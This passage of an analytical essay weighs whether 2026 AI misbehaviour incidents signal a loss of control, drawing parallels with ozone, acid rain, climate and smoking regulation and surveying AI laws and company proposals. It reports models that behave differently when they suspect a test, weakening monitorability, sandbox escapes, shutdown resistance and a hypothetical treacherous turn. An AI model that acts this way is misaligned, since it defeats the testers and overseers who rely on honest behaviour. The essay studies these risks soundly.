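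The contrived-test explanation therefore seems too narrow to cover the whole record. The remaining cases could be either early signs or ordinary faults, because both explanations predict roughly what people saw in 2026. They make different predictions about later models, but the best evidence about that comes from tests that the models may recognise as tests.

### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it otherwise would, just as drivers slow down when they notice a police car, so its test results may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

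The effect can be put into numbers. Let *a* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *s* the share of those in which it misbehaves, and *u* the share in which it misbehaves when it suspects nothing. The rate that testers measure is

measured rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

The public mostly needs to know *u*, the rate of misbehavior when a model does not suspect a test, because people using a model for real work are not testing it. If the measured rate is 3.1% and the model never suspects a test, *u* is also 3.1%. If it suspects a test in 43% of scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of them, *u* is 3.1 / 0.57, or 5.4%. If it suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, *u* could be as high as 3.1 / 0.04, or 78%. The 3.1%, 43% and 96% figures come from different tests, so 78% is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, but the calculation shows that *u* can be high despite a low measured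 rate when a model nearly always suspects a test.

The 43% figure comes from Anthropic, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the company arrived at it. Investigators used tools that reveal part of a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and between 32% and 36% for two other recent Claude models.

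Suspicion of being tested could also explain why newer models do better in tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Cornfield's method from the smoking dispute can be used to work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that training changed nothing between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. The share of scenarios in which the model suspects nothing must then have fallen as steeply as the measured rate of misbehavior, to about a thirteenth of what it was. Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test about 92% of the time if Mythos 5 never did, and more often if Mythos 5 sometimes did.

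AISI's 96% is high enough for awareness of testing to account for the whole improvement, and Anthropic's 43% is far too low, but the two figures measure different things. The 96% probably exaggerates the effect, because a model may consider that it is in a test without believing it or changing what it does. Anthropic's tools may have missed some cases in which the model suspected a test. Awareness of testing could explain the whole improvement only under rather extreme assumptions, and it seems more likely that training produced some of it.

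A model that believes it is in a test may also do things it would avoid elsewhere. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 repeatedly justified its attacks by saying that its targets were simulated. If suspicion has this effect, *s* is larger than *u* and the test overstates the danger. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Until someone measures both, the same test result can support either an alarming or a reassuring conclusion.

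The problem may well grow. Much of what researchers know about a model's suspicions comes from its written reasoning, which monitors also rely on to catch an agent before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. By contrast, carbon dioxide did not behave differently when measured, and climate scientists' and chemists' instruments improved while they waited.

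### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Even if the alarmed reading of the incidents is right and future models still break their instructions, much more has to go wrong before people permanently lose control of them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) draw attention to those further steps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Two of them argued in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

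They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. For example, a new drug discovered by AI would still have to go through clinical trials. They regard alignment as only one of several defences and think the most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from failures. On this view, OpenAI's 19 cases are a reason to strengthen hospitals' computer systems and government websites as well as to train better models.

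Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the strongest warnings mainly about Good's old idea that machines will design ever better machines, though they take it seriously enough to test it. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, and models have improved on these very fast. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between these results and performance on long, open-ended work. In their first trial, agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The team plans to repeat the trial regularly with newer models.

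METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Claude model on tasks with verifiable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, but was uncertain about that. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. A defender of Kapoor and colleagues could reply that solving a stated problem is different from deciding which problem is worth studying.

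The argument about slow institutions is more convincing for the benefits of AI than for its dangers. A hospital must change its procedures before it can use AI well, but an agent can download the hospital's data without any such change. The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months, and that delay left a weakness open. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly answer that this is why they want institutions reformed, and that none of the known incidents came close to catastrophe.

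### What result would change people's minds?

Climate scientists distinguished warming caused by greenhouse gases from warming caused by the sun by finding places where the two would produce different temperatures. The explanations for AI misbehaviour also predict different results for future measurements.

| Measurement | If it is an early sign of lost control | If it is an ordinary fault | If contrived tests produce it |
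|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in more capable models | Rises, or falls only in tests that models recognise | Falls as training improves | Depends on the design of the test |
| Behaviour that training has removed | Returns in unfamiliar situations | Mostly stays away | Returns when someone provokes it |
| Rate in ordinary use | At least as high as in tests | Similar to that in tests | Close to zero |
| Resistance to shutdown | Grows when the model has more to lose | Unrelated to what it has to lose | Disappears when the instructions are clear |

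The last row follows from Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot, which should resist more when being shut down would make it miss more games. Researchers could vary the amount of unfinished work in the o3 experiment and count how often the model interfered. If interference rose steadily with the amount of unfinished work, the pattern would resemble the higher cancer rates among heavier smokers. It would be strong evidence for planning, because a mere habit of clearing away obstacles gives no reason to expect that rise.

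So far, the results for more capable models are mixed. Mythos 5.2 was more capable than its predecessors and broke out of the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed the company's alignment tests. Results from two companies over a few months are not enough to establish a trend, especially when outsiders can't repeat either set of tests.

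People who expect a loss of control should become less worried if the rate of misbehaviour falls over several generations of much more capable models, in tests that independent researchers run and that the models cannot tell from ordinary work. People who regard the faults as ordinary should become more worried if a form of misbehaviour persists, or keeps coming back in new settings, after several companies have tried hard to remove it. Kapoor and colleagues have already described part of what would change their minds. They would see an early warning if agents began to produce open-ended research that expert reviewers accepted, though this would show only that AI can speed up its own development, not that people would lose control of it.

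Any such test would be more persuasive if both sides agreed on it beforehand. They had not agreed on one before the incidents of 2026, so each side could interpret the incidents to fit what it already believed.

### Could the evidence come before an extinction?

Some of the argument that AI could cause extinction can be tested before a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for a loss of control: ability, tendency and opportunity. Researchers can measure the first two in controlled tests, and companies can judge the third because they know where they have installed their agents. If all three held for a real system, an assessment body could accept the mechanism for a loss of control while people still had time to respond.

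The remaining question is whether a system beyond human control would kill everyone. Schindler's team could pour acid into one remote lake in Ontario because there were thousands of others, but there is only one human population. The nearest substitute for such an experiment would be a small and temporary loss of control, such as an agent that kept running for days despite its operators' efforts to stop it. That would convince many people that the danger was real, but others would take the operators' eventual success in stopping it as evidence that they could regain control again.

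Years of good behaviour would not rule out Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. To rule that out, researchers would have to learn what a system aims at by examining its internal workings, and their tools can so far reveal only part of them.

A panel would therefore probably have to judge the last step by reasoning from the earlier ones. Charney's panel did something similar for carbon dioxide in 1979, but it could start from measurements of how the gas absorbs heat and equations that physicists had tested for decades. Researchers have no equally reliable theory of how an AI system much more capable than its makers would behave.

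## Did governments act before there was consensus?

Governments can act while experts are still arguing about a warning. They signed treaties on ozone, acid rain and greenhouse warming before any assessment body had concluded that the suspected cause was responsible for harm already observed. But among the main measures listed here, only two, both on ozone, required emission cuts that early.

| Case and agreement on attribution | Measure | Timing | Binding cuts? |
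|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1988 | US ban on CFC spray cans, 1977 | 11 years before | Yes |
| | Vienna Convention, 1985 | 3 years before | No |
| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1 year before | Yes |
| Acid rain, 1981 | Geneva Convention, 1979 | 2 years before | No |
| | Helsinki sulphur protocol, 1985 | 4 years after | Yes |
| | US Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | 9 years after | Yes |
| Warming, 1995 | UN climate convention, 1992 | 3 years before | No |
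| | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 2 years after | For rich countries |
| Smoking, 1957 | US law on warning labels, 1965 | 8 years after | No |
| | US ban on broadcast advertising, 1971 | 14 years after | No |

Each of the early measures followed some official agreement. American panels had accepted the mechanism for CFCs in 1976 and for carbon dioxide in 1979, and the OECD had found in 1977 that sulphur crosses borders. Governments therefore acted once all or part of the mechanism was accepted, without waiting for attribution.

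### Treaties, bans and warning labels

The American ban on CFC spray cans came several years before similar action in most of Europe, according to the European Environment Agency. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, countries agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limits. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology on the New Jersey Institute of Technology's website, dates the end of the Antarctic expedition to October 1987, so governments signed before its results were complete. However, they already knew about the ozone hole, so they had more than theory to act on.

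In Geneva in 1979, European and North American governments promised to reduce air pollution that crosses borders, but gave no figures. Sweden and Norway wanted firm cuts. West Germany resisted them until 1982, when it changed sides, largely out of fear for its forests. In 1983 it ordered its power stations to clean their smoke, and in 1985 it signed the Helsinki protocol, which committed its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join. The warning about forests was exaggerated, but it helped to bring about cuts that were needed to protect lakes. In 1990 the United States passed a law that aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level and allowed power stations to trade permits.

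The 1992 climate convention committed governments to the principle that a "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It gave rich countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets, but the United States never ratified it. The world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990.

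Governments acted late on smoking, even though officials had accepted the evidence in 1957. A week after the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed warnings that smoking could cause death. In 1965 Congress replaced them with a milder label saying that smoking might be "hazardous", and barred the commission for several years from requiring any warning in advertisements. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television the same year. If consensus dates from 1964, these measures followed within two years.

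### What made early action possible?

CFCs were easiest to give up in spray cans, because manufacturers could switch to propane and butane, which were cheaper, or to pumps and roll-ons. They were harder to replace in refrigerators. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont, the largest producer, to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused in March. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings that same month, and three weeks after the refusal DuPont said it would stop as substitutes became available. The sequence suggests that the panel's findings changed the company's position and that the availability of substitutes determined how fast it could stop.

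Other cases fit this pattern fairly well. In 1992 wind and solar power cost far more than coal, and governments promised little. Power stations could remove sulphur from their smoke by the 1970s, but the equipment was expensive and the owners fought requirements to install it. Many American stations later met their limits more cheaply by switching to low-sulphur coal.

Having few producers was not enough to bring early regulation. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made negotiations simpler, but six companies sold nearly all American cigarettes, and governments did not restrict them early. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas the tobacco companies had little else to sell.

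Cheap first steps help governments start acting but don't ensure that they continue. World CFC production fell after the mid-1970s, then rose again in the 1980s as manufacturers used more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning. Emissions also kept rising after the climate convention, another cheap first step. Warning labels cost very little, yet American smokers waited eight years for them after the first official findings.

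The Montreal Protocol's members could tighten it without negotiating a new treaty, and its regular scientific reviews gave them opportunities to do so. WMO and UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998) lists changes to the treaty in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Governments could therefore start with a limit that later proved much too weak.

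Developing countries opposed a faster timetable for phasing out CFCs in 1989, citing scientific uncertainty and the cost of substitutes. Rich countries addressed the second objection in 1990 by agreeing to a fund to help pay for the change. Members of the climate convention, like those of the ozone treaty, meet regularly to review their commitments, but for decades they had no cheap replacement for most fossil fuels. Affordable substitutes therefore explain the early cuts in CFCs better than treaty design, though the design made it easier to use those substitutes as they appeared.

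### Laws on AI

The European Union has already passed a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A code of practice that companies can follow to comply lists loss of control among the risks they must assess.

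Relative to the state of scientific agreement, the AI Act came earlier than any measure on the four older warnings. The EU adopted it in 2024, and no assessment body has yet agreed that AI would lead to a loss of control. But the act also covers other dangers, and on loss of control it mainly requires companies to look for the risk and manage it. It doesn't limit how capable a model may become, so in that respect it is closer to the Vienna Convention's research duties than to the Montreal Protocol's limits.

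California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models should write and publish safety plans. People can agree on that policy while disagreeing widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

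The US Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

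| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

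Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at once, most of it would not apply until mid-2028.

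### The companies' own proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but were not yet asking for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defended this preparation by arguing that without it, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

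In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that, under deadlines added since the signing, the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and meet January dates for control standards and board reviews.

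On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control over the pace of development. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, but it would not delay the public's use of the model.

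Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up, a good reason to want a law that binds them all. But 14 days is a small sacrifice compared with what Amodei wants the law to require.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the last point without argument.

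AI meets some of the conditions that helped with ozone. A few companies build the leading American models, and audits cost little compared with training them. But Chinese companies also build advanced models, and anyone can download and modify some of these models. Customers who need a more capable model also have no obvious substitute. Weaker models may be good enough for many jobs, as propane was for spray cans, but the leading companies compete largely on having the most capable model.

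### The cost of a false alarm

If John Snow had been wrong about the Broad Street pump, removing its handle would only have made people walk further for water. The European Environment Agency uses the case to show that the cost of being wrong matters as much as the strength of the evidence. The comparison can be put into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is true, *C* the cost of a measure, and *D* the damage that people would suffer while waiting for proof. If early action would prevent all of that damage, and waiting would settle the question, acting now costs less on average when

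*C* < *p* × (*C* + *D*).

*D* must be more than four times *C* if the chance is 20%, and more than 19 times *C* if it is 5%. The ban on spray cans passed such a test easily because *C* was so small. A long halt to AI development would have a much harder test to pass.

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, delaying AI by a year because of a false alarm would lead to many deaths it could have prevented.

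With extinction, the formula can also justify too much action, because the damage is so great that even a tiny probability appears to justify any sacrifice. The same argument could be made for almost any invented catastrophe. Acting on a warning still requires evidence that the danger is plausible and that the proposed measure would reduce it. A pause by American companies alone, for example, might just give the lead to less careful developers.

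Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm afterwards. Programmers repaired many computer systems before 2000, so people could not tell from the few failures on 1 January whether the repairs had been necessary. If strict rules kept AI under control, critics could likewise say the rules had been unnecessary.

### Are the companies writing rules for themselves?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", or regulation that an industry shapes for its own benefit. He argues that testing and auditing impose fixed costs (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it, while a company with $20 million spends half. Sacks thinks such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models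 that businesses use. In September he had already presented the alarm over AI as a political ploy by the largest companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

The concern about fixed costs is sound, but a law can exempt small developers. The EU's duties on systemic risk apply only to the most powerful models, and California reserves its strictest requirements for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, such exemptions can leave out smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

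Companies may also use their influence to weaken the rules. In October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic was protecting its business, but it does not fit Sacks's theory that big companies want rules too heavy for their rivals. Similarly, the tobacco industry got a weaker warning in the American cigarette-labelling law of 1965 than officials had proposed.

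In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race could lead to the worst outcomes but objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it. His objection to who writes the rules does not weaken the case for having them.

A company with a financial stake can also support a measure that the public needs. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs when it backed international limits on them in 1986, but its motives had no bearing on whether chlorine was destroying ozone.

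### Waiting for attribution may mean waiting for the damage

The European Environment Agency argues that preventing a disaster usually requires acting before there is strong proof, especially when the harm is delayed and irreversible. It cites a 1999 forecast that past exposure to asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. By then, no ban could prevent these cases. The ozone layer also recovers slowly. Governments began to limit CFCs before scientists agreed on the cause of ozone loss, but scientists still expect the Antarctic hole to persist until about the 2060s.

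Agreement on attribution would come too late to prevent a permanent loss of control of AI, so anyone who insists on it before acting has in effect decided never to act against that danger. A sceptic can reasonably ask instead for agreement on mechanism, which preceded the American spray-can ban and the climate convention. Supporters of early action can answer that AI may advance too quickly for governments to wait as long as they did over warming.

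How much agreement a government should require before acting depends on the measure. If the warning is false, compulsory incident reports and evaluators inside companies waste some money and staff time, but they also produce evidence that a panel could use. A long halt would cost far more and leave researchers with fewer new systems to study. Australia's government would have learned of the Medicare breach sooner if prompt reporting had been compulsory, which would have been useful whether the breach was an early sign of lost control or the result of an ordinary fault.
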